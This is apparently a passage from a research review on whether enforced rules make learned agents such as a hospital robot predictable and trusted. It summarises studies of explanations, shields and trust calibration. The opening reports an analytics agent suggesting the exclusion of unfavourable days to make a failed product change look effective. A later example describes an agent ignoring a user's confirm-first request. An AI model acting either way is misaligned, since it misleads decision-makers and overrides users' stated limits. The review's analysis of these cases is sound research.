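The same freedom caused problems when staff wanted a positive result. In several sessions, the agent suggested leaving out days with unfavourable data, which makes a useless product change look effective. Banning the exclusion of days would not work, because a day's data are sometimes faulty. Whether an exclusion is honest depends on the reason for it, which software cannot determine from the command.

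Daley and colleagues separated two uses of the agent. Staff looking for a fault may examine any data they like, but a decision to launch a product should rest on the measures, success criteria and duration that they fixed before the experiment began. Someone can then check the decision against a record instead of having to judge motives. Meta audits sessions for such practices after they end, so for now a manager may learn that the agent gave bad advice only after a colleague has received it.

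## Can users learn the rules and predict the agent?

The studies of deployed systems did not measure how often people correctly predicted what the system would do. A rule helps a nurse predict the robot only if she has learned it, still remembers it and recognises when it applies. Suppose the robot stops at every uncleared fire door. If she remembers this 80% of the time and notices that a door is uncleared 90% of the time, she uses the rule on 72% of occasions. On the rest she guesses among five actions, so her share of correct predictions is

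0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 0.2 ≈ 78%

even though the robot follows the rule every time.

Researchers have tested parts of this chain, mostly with simulations and volunteers recruited online. Their results are hard to combine. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies of how people understand AI systems, finds that the field has no common concept or method.

### Trees, text and code

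The format of the rules affects how well people can use them. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested this with 231 people and a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. The car followed a decision tree that a person had specified, in which three yes-or-no questions led to one of eight outcomes. The explanation was therefore complete and exact, as it would be for an agent with a positive rule in every state.

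Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, such as "move right and speed up". Finally, each participant repeated the task with an explanation of the policy in one of four formats: a tree diagram, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of that text, or program code.

People predicted the car best with the tree. They got about 1.3 more of the four answers right than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the basic text. The researchers also calculated a score that took confidence into account:

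score = Σ cδ after the explanation − Σ cδ before it

Here δ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who replaces a wrong answer at confidence 0.6 with a correct one at 0.8 gains 1.4 points. On this measure, the tree scored about 2.5 points higher than the simplified text, and the code scored about 1.4 points higher than the text.

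Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the code, so a hospital that puts up the notice its staff prefer might choose one that helps them less. The tree may have succeeded partly because a reader can follow one branch and ignore the others. A tree can also show which rule takes precedence. If the first question is "Is there an uncleared fire door ahead?" and "yes" leads to "stop", a nurse can see that the robot will stop even if there is an emergency bed behind it.

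The best format may depend on the reader. The simplified text did better relative to the tree among people with little computing experience. But only 46 participants reported having any, and the tree still did best overall, so it probably helped many beginners too. Code worked badly for some people, and one participant called it "functionally useless". The study did not test whether people could still predict the car's behavior a week later without the explanation.

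### Working out a pattern from experience

People who have no list of rules must learn from what they see. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn a system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Online workers played a game in which an AI adviser called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's advice or have a computer work out the answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 if he was wrong, while using the computer earned nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average only when

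4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, or p > 80%

The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not rely on their own expertise. To earn a lot, they had to learn when Marvin made mistakes.

One worker's choices show how slowly this can happen. Marvin was wrong about every small circle, whatever its colour. The worker first learned to reject Marvin's advice on small red circles, but kept accepting it on small blue ones. After several losses she began to reject the advice on blue circles too, then wrongly accepted it on a red one again. She acted as though colour was irrelevant only after about 45 rounds. A porter who learns about the hospital robot by watching it could make similar mistakes, such as deciding that it stops at fire doors only when it is carrying medicines.

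Simple patterns were easier to learn. Teams scored higher when Marvin's mistakes fitted one description, such as "red and square", than when they fitted either of two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores also generally fell as workers saw more features of each object. However, adding conditions to a single description raised scores, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

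It also mattered how consistently Marvin's mistakes matched the description. In some versions, he made mistakes only on objects that fitted the description, though not on all of them, and the share of workers who made the correct decision rose over time. In another version, he was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that did not, and the share stayed close to 50%.

The payments may explain part of this. When Marvin was never wrong outside the description, accepting its advice there always earned 4 cents. With a 15% error rate, accepting earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so even workers who had learned the pattern had little reason to accept. The experiments were also small, with 25 workers per condition, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam, which may have removed honest workers who failed to learn. Few studies have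 followed up the result, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes research comparing different patterns of AI errors as scarce.

### A few short rules or many exact ones

A hospital can tell its staff the rules so that they don't have to work them out themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) similarly proposes that developers test an AI adviser and tell users how it performs on particular groups of cases. But staff still have to remember what they are told, and Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that each separate pattern makes this harder.

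Suppose engineers could write either twelve exact rules that cover 40% of the robot's steps or three short ones that cover 30%. If nurses remember all three short rules but only six of the twelve, and each of the twelve covers an equal share of steps, they can use a rule on 30% of steps with the short list and 20% with the long one, even though the long list covers more steps.

A short description of a learned policy is usually less accurate than a long one, and Bansal and colleagues warn that making an error boundary simpler may make it less consistent. Simplifying an enforced rule instead reduces the agent's performance. For example, "Walking speed within two metres of anyone" also slows the robot beside a person behind a glass wall, where a more exact rule would let it drive on. Engineers have to decide whether a rule that staff can remember is worth that loss.

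Reminders could make a longer list of rules workable. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could cope with a somewhat more complex error boundary if they had a running record of the errors they had seen. In the hospital, a sign on each fire door and a painted line along Corridor B would remind staff of the rule and show them where it applies. A light on the robot could signal that it has detected a person, which a sign can't show.

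### Showing people selected behaviour

Engineers can also leave the policy unconstrained and show people what it does where its choice matters most. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, define a critical state as one where acting at random would be much worse than acting well. One version of the definition is

highest Q(s,a) − average Q(s,a) > t

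where both terms cover all actions in state s, and engineers choose the threshold t. The hospital robot's earlier Q-values were 8.1, 7.3, 6.2, 5.9 and 5.1. Their average is 6.5, so the difference is only 1.6. If someone steps in front of the robot, stopping might be worth 5 and each of the other four actions −15. The average is then −11 and the difference 16. With t at 10, only the second state is critical.

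Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to critical states in the video game Pong. They showed most of the 72 participants a small set of these states, in which the policy made at most one kind of error, and told the rest only that the policy won 95% of the time. Participants then said whether they would take control in six situations. Those who had seen the policy choose a wrong action were more likely to say they would take over in some of these situations. But almost half of those who had seen it act correctly would still have taken over unnecessarily in a similar critical state.

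The second study used two neural networks that steered a car on a simulated highway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed at similar rates, once every 700 and 640 steps respectively, but the less trained network failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. Software chose what to show by taking the most critical 10% of 10,000 recorded steps, sorting them into ten groups of similar states and picking the most critical state from each group.

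Each of the 60 participants learned about both networks from either these ten critical states, a one-minute drive or randomly chosen states. Only those who saw the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse network. This is better evidence than a rating of how well they understood the network, but participants only said what they would do and did not predict the car's next move.

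The method relies on the network's own estimates. If the hospital robot has never learned that fire doors matter, its Q-values for stopping and driving on at a fire door will be similar, and the software won't select that scene. A nurse would have to notice that none of the ten scenes showed a fire door. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach places a heavy burden on users. With an enforced fire-door rule, the nurse doesn't have to generalise from examples. Critical states would be more useful in situations that the hospital's rules don't cover.

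### Rules that users write

People might remember a rule better if they had written it themselves, but they would first have to write one that works. In *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022) asked 28 people, most with little or no programming experience, to correct a simulated robot that had learned each task in one kitchen and then failed in another. Participants explained in their own words what had gone wrong and gave a rule to prevent it.

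| Task | Cause of the failure | Understood the failure | Gave a correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a salad | Whole tomatoes but no slices | 79% | 71% |
| Bake a cake | Almond flour but no wheat flour | 71% | 61% |
| Deliver coffee | A carpet on which the robot got stuck | 82% | 61% |

Participants also tried to build their rules from visual programming blocks, and even those who had given a correct rule in words struggled. A hospital that wants rules from its nurses should probably let them write ordinary sentences and have someone else translate them.

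The researchers turned some answers into shields and retrained the robot with them. With a correct shield, it learned to make the salad in the new kitchen about 30% faster than without one. One incorrect rule made it fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. There were still no slices, so the rule applied again and the robot looped endlessly. Another made it move one tile down, one right and one up to avoid the carpet. The first time, this put the robot back on the carpet, but the second time it reached the delivery point. The robot learned faster and earned more reward with this rule than with the correct one, although the rule worked only in that room. A good score in one ward is therefore weak evidence that a nurse's rule is sound, and van Waveren and colleagues suggest testing such rules in a range of settings.

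Neither the study nor the earlier work on spoken overlays tested whether people who wrote a rule could predict the robot better afterwards.

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, went further and let people edit an agent's whole policy. Fifty participants, ten in each of five groups, played a cooking game with an agent for four rounds in each of two kitchens. For three of the groups, the agent started with the same decision tree and never changed it by itself:

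- One group could edit the tree between rounds by changing its questions, its actions and their probabilities.
- One group could look at the tree but not change it.
- One group never saw the tree.

In a fourth group, the agent retrained itself between rounds and showed people the resulting tree. The fifth played with a neural network.

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only look at it, and they improved over the four rounds. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced players to pass items to each other, editing gave no significant advantage. Only looking at the tree didn't raise scores in either kitchen. Teams with the neural network did best overall, but that agent was already the stronger player. With simulated partners, it had averaged 403 points to the tree's 315 in one kitchen and 295 to 171 in the other.

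Looking at the trees did not help, perhaps partly because the original trees had only two or three end points. The agent also chose its action at each end point by probability, so someone who had memorized the tree could still be unsure what the agent would do next. In the optional kitchen, people familiar with decision trees improved more than others, and ratings of the editing software varied widely.

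We cannot tell from these scores whether writing the rules helps people predict the agent, because editing the rules changes the agent as well as what the person knows about it. A better test would pair each author with someone who only reads the finished rules, then compare how well the two predict the agent in new situations. Any difference would come from having written the rules. The reader might even do better, because an author may predict what she meant a rule to do rather than what it does. For example, the person who told the robot to fetch a plate first presumably expected a salad. Even if writing the rules does help, most users in a hospital would not benefit, because a few people write the rules and hundreds only read them.

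### When the policy or the rules change

Suppose again that rules cover 30% of the robot's steps, and that a nurse predicts its action correctly 98% of the time where a rule applies and 50% of the time elsewhere, for an overall accuracy of 64%. The hospital then retrains the robot but keeps the rules. If her experience of the old policy becomes useless and she has to guess among five actions, her accuracy falls to 20% outside the rules and 43% overall. Without any rules, her overall accuracy would have fallen from 50% to 20%.

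If the hospital instead changes all the rules without telling her, she may be wrong every time one applies, which would lower her overall accuracy to 35%. A colleague who knew the policy equally well but had never learned the rules would score 41%, because some of her guesses would be right. Bansal and colleagues recommend updates that avoid new errors in cases where users have learned to trust the system. They cite earlier experiments in which a more accurate model made a team perform worse because it introduced such errors. A hospital can apply this principle by adding rules where none applied before and changing existing ones only when it must.

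People are also poor at judging whether an update has helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) analysed the choices of 280 people who corrected an agent in a grid-world game. The agent earned points for blue and green balls, and lost them for red balls, lava and each step. After each of five rounds of corrections, the software proposed the policy from a prepared set that best matched the corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose one. The researchers told them that an update could make the agent worse.

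Some participants watched both policies on the board they had just corrected, while others watched them on a random board or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and received every update automatically. In that group, 65% of the updates improved the agent's average score across 18 boards.

When an update made the agent worse across those boards, people who saw the most contrasting board chose the better policy 72.7% of the time. People who saw the familiar board did so 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The familiar board was best only for judging performance on that same board. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with the boards they saw, so satisfaction was again a poor indicator of usefulness.

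The software had to calculate both policies' scores to choose the board, so it could have just told people which policy scored higher. A demonstration is more useful when the score leaves out something people care about, such as whether the robot frightens patients. The participants judged which policy was better but did not predict its next action, so the study does not show how quickly people learn new behaviour after an update.

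A hospital can compare rules more completely, because software can list every situation in which the old and new rules permit different actions. Engineers can then group these situations into a short notice, such as "The robot now keeps left in Corridor B". The notice cannot cover changes in the learned policy where no rule applies, so after retraining, staff would still need to see how the new policy acts in the situations where its behaviour has changed most.

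## Do users trust the agent more, and with good reason?

A nurse may correctly predict what the robot will do and still refuse to work with her back to it, and a visitor may trust it completely without being able to predict its behavior at all.

### What people say, what they do and whether they are right

Stated trust is the trust people report when a researcher asks, usually on a scale from 1 to 7, while reliance is shown in their behavior. A nurse relies on the robot when she crosses Corridor B without looking up from her notes, and her trust is calibrated if she relies on it only where it is dependable.

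Whether she should rely on it depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Suppose that not looking up saves her an amount g, a mistake costs her l, and the robot does what she expects with probability p. Relying on it pays on average only if

p·g > (1 − p)·l, or p > l/(g + l)

If a mistake costs 20 times as much as she saves by not looking, p must be above 20/21, or about 95%.

Now suppose the robot does what she expects 98% of the time where a rule applies and 60% of the time elsewhere, and that rules cover 30% of its steps. Overall, it does what she expects 71% of the time. If she assumes 71% everywhere, she has the average right but never relies on the robot, so she doesn't benefit from the rules. A colleague who assumes 98% everywhere relies on the robot even where no rule applies, and there it surprises her 40% of the time.

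*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways trust can be faulty. Poor calibration means that a person's trust does not match what the agent can do. Poor resolution means that the person trusts the agent in different situations from those it can handle. The nurse who assumes 71% in every situation has good calibration on average but no resolution. Resolution matters more once an agent has a rule layer, because the layer makes it very reliable in some situations and leaves the rest to the learned policy.

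Many studies measure only stated trust. Huang and colleagues' highway study was stricter, counting trust as appropriate only if participants favoured the better network both in their ratings and in their choices about taking control. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) recorded people's stated trust in a robot in each round, along with how much they spent on monitoring it. Trust grew fastest when the robot always behaved as people expected. A robot that sometimes departed from their expectations performed better but gained trust more slowly. That robot's trust score averaged 0.74 in the last round, compared with 0.55 for a robot with a random policy.

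### The missing experiment

A direct test of a rule layer would use one learned policy and four groups of people:

| | People do not know the rules | People know the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules not enforced | Starting point | Effect of the notice alone |
| Rules enforced | Effect of the behaviour alone | Effect of both |

If trust were equally high whether or not the rules on the wall notice were enforced, people would be trusting the notice rather than the robot's behaviour. If their trust were well founded, it would be higher when the rules were enforced, and only in the situations those rules cover.

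A brief search found no study that varies just these two things on a learned agent. *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust* (2021) varies how a person marks a zone that a robot must avoid and how the robot shows that it has understood, including a version with no feedback. This tests disclosure, but the zone changes the robot's map rather than limiting a learned policy. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that trust requires both safety guarantees and the ability to understand a system's behaviour. They summarise a shield as a decision tree that sorts states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. Their trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield, which should make them easier to read but doesn't show that anyone trusts the agent more.

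*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with and without a safety layer. One version of the layer replaced any action that a network estimated was too risky with one chosen by a separate safety policy. The 270 participants watched videos of an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. It succeeded in normal conditions, failed when an attacker interfered with its actions, and succeeded under attack once it had a safety mechanism. Participants saw the safety mechanism and the success under attack together, so their answers cannot separate the effects of the two. The researchers also measured trust mainly through comprehension questions about what the agent would do and why.

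Their results do show that higher confidence doesn't always come with higher accuracy. Participants had to pick the safer of two agents and rate their confidence. In one of the nine conditions, 40% picked correctly, which is worse than guessing, and the reported share of high confidence was 52.6%. In another, 83% picked correctly, but the share of high confidence was 44.4%.

### Preferences and explanations for a learning robot

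*Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the missing experiment. At the University of Naples, 26 people each watched a robot learn to reach a goal on a grid. They placed the goal and the obstacles and gave the robot one of four preferences: pass obstacles clockwise, pass them anticlockwise, keep to the north or keep to the south.

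Each participant saw four versions of the robot. One used the preference, one explained its actions, one did both and one did neither. The explanations compared the chosen action with an alternative, for instance by describing what would have happened if the robot had gone the other way. Participants then rated the robot from 1 to 7 on six questions. The table gives the p-value for each significant difference, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the two versions were equal.

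| Rating | Preferences only, against neither | Both, against neither | Both, against explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understood why it moved that way | not significant | .004 | .001 |
| I understood what it would do next | not significant | .009 | .002 |
| It behaved as I expected | not significant | .003 | .002 |
| I would feel safe with it again | not significant | .003 | .002 |
| I would feel comfortable with it again | .036 | below .001 | .005 |
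| I would find it reliable | not significant | .020 | not significant |

(For feeling safe, the paper reports the comparison of both with neither as p < .001, but the test statistic it gives corresponds to .003.)

Compared with plain learning, preferences alone raised only the comfort rating, while preferences with explanations raised all six ratings. Explanations alone did not make the robot seem more transparent than plain learning did, and people rated that version the least sociable of the four. People may find a robot more annoying when it explains why it is ignoring a request than when it ignores the request silently.

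The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest, because the four versions make six pairs to compare on every question and the paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by six, giving .0083. The results for predictability (.009), reliability (.020) and comfort with preferences alone (.036) would then no longer be significant. The sample was also small. With 26 people, a comparison of two versions has an 85% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so the study may have missed an effect of preferences alone.

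Participants rated safety, comfort and reliability, but not trust. They also reported whether they understood what the robot would do next, but nobody tested their predictions. In the earlier study of decision trees and text, people's ratings of an explanation were a poor guide to how well it helped them predict.

The plain version was also a biased baseline. Participants had to state a preference in both conditions, so they compared a robot that followed it with one that ignored it. In a hospital without a rule layer, nobody has asked the robot to keep right, so no request is being ignored.

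### Why the preference was not an enforced rule

The shield in the Naples study first checked whether the robot's chosen action was safe and, if not, picked a safe one at random. It then switched to the participant's preferred action only if that was also safe and

Q(s, preferred action) ≥ Q(s, chosen action)

A greedy agent always chooses the action with the highest Q-value, so apart from those random replacements, the shield acts only when there is a tie. In the hospital example, the robot's Q-value is 8.1 for full speed and 5.9 for moving right. A preference for moving right would therefore never change what a greedy robot does.

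The preference has more influence during training. At the start, many Q-values are equal, so the preference can decide which action the robot takes. A learning robot also tries actions it does not rate highest. If it tries stopping (Q-value 5.1), the shield can replace this with moving right (Q-value 5.9). As the robot learns and explores less, the preference has less effect.

An enforced rule matters most when the policy favours a different action, but this shield stops enforcing preferences in exactly those cases. Participants also could not know when this would happen, because it depended on the Q-values. The weak result for preferences alone is therefore little evidence about rules that always hold. The better result for preferences with explanations may not apply to a hospital, because an enforced rule can make a robot stop or take a detour when its policy strongly favours going ahead,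 and staff may find that harder to accept.

The preferences also changed how well the robot learned. Going north or clockwise suited the task and brought rewards sooner, while going south or anticlockwise slowed learning. Some participants may therefore have been rating a more competent robot.

### A rule-based partner and a learned one

Siu and colleagues compared an entirely rule-based agent with one that had learned to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which two players build five piles of cards for a maximum of 25 points. Each player can see their partner's cards but not their own, and may give only limited hints, so they have to work out why their partner made each move.

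The rule-based agent, SmartBot, follows rules that a programmer wrote. The learned agent, Other-Play, was trained with a form of reinforcement learning meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. Both play well with copies of themselves, and their published average scores are 23.0 for SmartBot and 24.1 for Other-Play. In an earlier, smaller experiment, Other-Play had averaged 15.8 with people.

Twenty-nine people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = .709). But when participants compared the agents afterwards, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. All four differences were significant.

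Some participants preferred the partner they had done worse with. Three reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

| Participant | Total over three games with Other-Play | Total over three games with SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 |

If the aim is a high score, these preferences look unfounded, but three games are a small sample and the cards differed between games.

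The finding on trust also depends on how the researchers asked, because the difference appeared only when people compared the two agents directly. When participants rated the statement "I do not trust the agent" after each game, their ratings did not differ significantly between the agents. The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play much worse than the 10 novices did on several measures, including teamwork and comfort, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts depend on recognising familiar situations, which does not work with a partner whose moves make no sense to them. One player complained that Other-Play threw away the information he gave it. If the same holds in a hospital, porters with the most experience of shared corridors may be the least patient with an unpredictable robot.

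The study compared SmartBot, which had a rule for every situation, with Other-Play, which had none, so it cannot show whether a few enforced rules would have made Other-Play more trusted. Participants did not see SmartBot's rules, and with only one agent of each kind, their preference could also reflect quirks of these two programs. Siu and colleagues propose adding a rule layer of "logic filters" to stop learned agents from making obvious mistakes, but they did not test one.

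### An override that pilots accept

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) provides field evidence about an override. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 G (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot. It works like the switch to a fallback controller, except that it overrides a human instead of a learned policy.

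Its designers ranked three principles: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. To find out what would impede a pilot, they asked pilots to fly towards the ground, pull up when they reached their own limit, and rate their anxiety. The system therefore waits until 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still avoid the ground. Pilots told researchers it does not act sooner than they would.

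Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it seldom intervened needlessly. They also valued its reliability in tests and its pull-up manoeuvre, because it matched their training. A display also helped by letting them anticipate when the system would take over. It shows two arrowheads that move towards each other as the aircraft nears the threshold and meet when the system intervenes.

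The familiar manoeuvre suggests that engineers should choose a substitute action that people already expect from careful drivers, such as slowing down and keeping to one side. Needless interventions are harder to avoid in the hospital because a rule meant to make a robot predictable may apply all day, while Auto-GCAS guards against one rare event. Staff will notice when the layer needlessly makes the robot brake for a coat stand, though they probably won't notice when it corrects the robot's position in Corridor B.

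Operational pilots have had less direct experience of Auto-GCAS. In an online survey of 142 Air Force fighter pilots, only about 12% said they had experienced an activation. Most of the others had to form an opinion from training, displays and what they heard. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues (2014) describe false gossip that the system had failed on a crashed aircraft, which did not have it installed. Some pilots also believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system.

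Even so, there are signs that pilots' trust roughly matches what the system can do. Koltai and colleagues asked test pilots to plot their trust in the system against how capable they thought it was, and eleven did. They tended to start with too little trust and to move close to the ideal line with experience, ending slightly below it. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. They concluded that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, keeping a healthy scepticism while knowing that it had saved lives.

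The comparison with a rule layer on a learned agent has clear limits:

- A pilot knows what he was trying to do when the system overrode him. A nurse does not know what the learned policy proposed.
- Auto-GCAS has one purpose and one manoeuvre, so its behaviour is easy to learn.
- Pilots can switch it off. A patient in a corridor cannot switch off a robot.
- The test pilots helped to develop the system, which may have made them more favourable to it.

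The interviews also did not compare similar pilots with and without the system, so they cannot show what caused the trust. A controlled study in a racing simulator, *Safety with Agency* (2025), gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Its 83 participants drove without help, with a conventional safety filter, or with a new filter based on a control barrier function. Compared with no help, the new filter improved safety and satisfaction without reducing comfort or the drivers' sense of control. It also scored higher than the conventional filter on comfort, satisfaction and sense of control. The way a safety layer intervenes can therefore change how people feel about it. But the filter again corrected human drivers rather than a reinforcement-learning agent, and comfort and satisfaction are not the same as trust.

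### When an agent breaks a known rule

Users who know a rule can tell when an agent breaks it. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects trust in language-model agents. Thirty people familiar with such agents read logs of a simulated week. In one example, a user asks an agent always to get confirmation before adding a study session to the calendar. On day 2, the agent asks first. On day 4, it adds a session without asking and tells the user afterwards. The session fits the user's calendar without conflict.

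Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at three points in the week. Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when the agent went from respecting the request to ignoring it, but rose by only 1.27 when the agent did the reverse. In logs where the agent respected the request, ignored it and then respected it again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the agent's final action as appropriate.

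This lasting loss of trust may be reasonable. If software enforced the request, the agent could not have ignored it, so a single violation shows that nothing enforces it, and later good behaviour does not change that. A rule layer could prevent the violation by holding the calendar entry until the user answers. But the study did not test such a layer, and its participants' own calendars were not at risk.

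Measuring trust without people may be unreliable. The same researchers used language models to judge how much simulated users would trust various agents. Claude Opus 5 averaged 4.72 out of 5 for understandability and 4.60 for technical competence, but it matched users' preferences about how far it should act alone only 52.4% of the time.

### A predictable car that people exploit

Predictable behaviour can raise trust while lowering performance. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals while an automated car tried to merge in front of them. Each participant met three versions of the automated car, 20 times each. One behaved transparently and signalled that it would give way, one acted unpredictably to make the driver yield, and one switched between the two.

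Drivers gave the transparent car a median trust rating of 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 3 for the switching car and 2 for the unpredictable one. They also found the transparent car easier to anticipate than the switching one, with medians of 6 and 4. All three cars used the same hard limit on estimated task cost, which included the risk of a collision. The ratings still differed, so a limit that people cannot observe may do little for trust.

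Drivers also learned to take advantage of the transparent car, holding their lane more often and letting it in less over repeated merges. Hospital visitors may likewise start walking in front of the robot if they discover that it always slows down for them. Earlier, the speed rule changed the robot's action on 10% of its steps and lowered its return by 0.80. If visitors' new habits raise that share to 20% and each override lowers the return by the same amount, the loss doubles to 1.60. Testing the rule before visitors have learned how the robot behaves would not reveal this added loss.

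The study cannot separate the effects of predictability and politeness, because the transparent car was also the most willing to give way. The researchers tried a transparent but assertive car in simulation and found that the other drivers exploited it just as much. However, they had programmed those drivers to become aggressive when the car was predictable, so this result is weak evidence about people. The participants were other road users, not the car's passengers, who might value a predictable car for different reasons.

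### Does trust spread beyond the rules?

The porter from the opening example has watched the robot keep right in Corridor B and expects it to do the same in Corridor C, where no rule applies. A simple formula shows how this can happen. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time, after it has happened on all n occasions so far, as

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After 30 runs in Corridor B, the porter's estimate is 31/32, or 97%. This is above the 95% he would need to step out without looking if his stakes are the same as the nurse's. He has never watched the robot in Corridor C, so his estimate there should be 1/2. If he treats the two corridors as one, he gets 97% for both and steps out without looking in both.

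Enforcement makes this mistake worse. If the robot had no rule layer, 30 runs on the right would be fair evidence that its policy tends to keep right, and it might do so in Corridor C as well. But the layer keeps the robot on the right in Corridor B whatever the policy proposes. By watching it there, the porter learns about the rule and almost nothing about the policy, which controls the robot's position in Corridor C.

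Some evidence suggests that people do trust such systems too much. Koltai and colleagues report that three of their 15 test pilots expected Auto-GCAS to change how they fly, and one said he was already more comfortable flying lower because of it. The system is meant to help pilots who are disoriented, overloaded or unconscious, not to let them fly closer to the ground. Some pilots worried that the arrowheads would encourage lower flying by showing exactly how close they were to the threshold, and Ho and colleagues also found that this display could change how pilots fly.

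In *Human Non-Compliance with Robot Spatial Ownership Communicated via Augmented Reality*, Chang, Luebbers and colleagues observed something similar on a simulated warehouse floor. Twenty people collected parts while a small drone worked in the same area. Their headsets coloured the floor to show who could use each square, and they were told to walk only on blue squares. Partway through, the system removed the blue path back to the workbench for 60 seconds. Five people crossed the forbidden squares, and at least one seems to have done so because the drone had been so consistent. All 20 reported feeling safe, and those who thought the drone was more intelligent checked its position less often.

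Here too, there is little evidence that trust spreads. The rules on the warehouse floor applied to the people as well as the drone, and participants who crossed also blamed a software fault or thought they could outrun the drone. Fifteen of the 20 stayed where they should. Most of the test pilots did not say that they would fly differently, and their trust ended slightly too low. However, pilots train to be sceptical, unlike hospital visitors.

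People can also fail to extend their trust to similar situations. In Huang and colleagues' Pong study, many participants wanted to take over from a policy even though they had seen it act correctly in a similar state. Whether people carry trust from one situation to another probably depends on how alike the two look to them, which may have little to do with which situations the engineers' rules cover.

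None of these studies measured trust separately in situations with and without rules. A hospital could test this in its own corridors. Before it switches on the keep-right rule, observers could count how often staff look up or step aside as the robot approaches in Corridor B, where the rule will apply, and Corridor C, where it won't, then repeat the count a month later. If staff become more relaxed only in Corridor B, they have learned where the rule applies. If they relax just as much in Corridor C, the rule has made them less careful around behaviour it does not control, and the hospital should mark the boundary more clearly or extend the rule.
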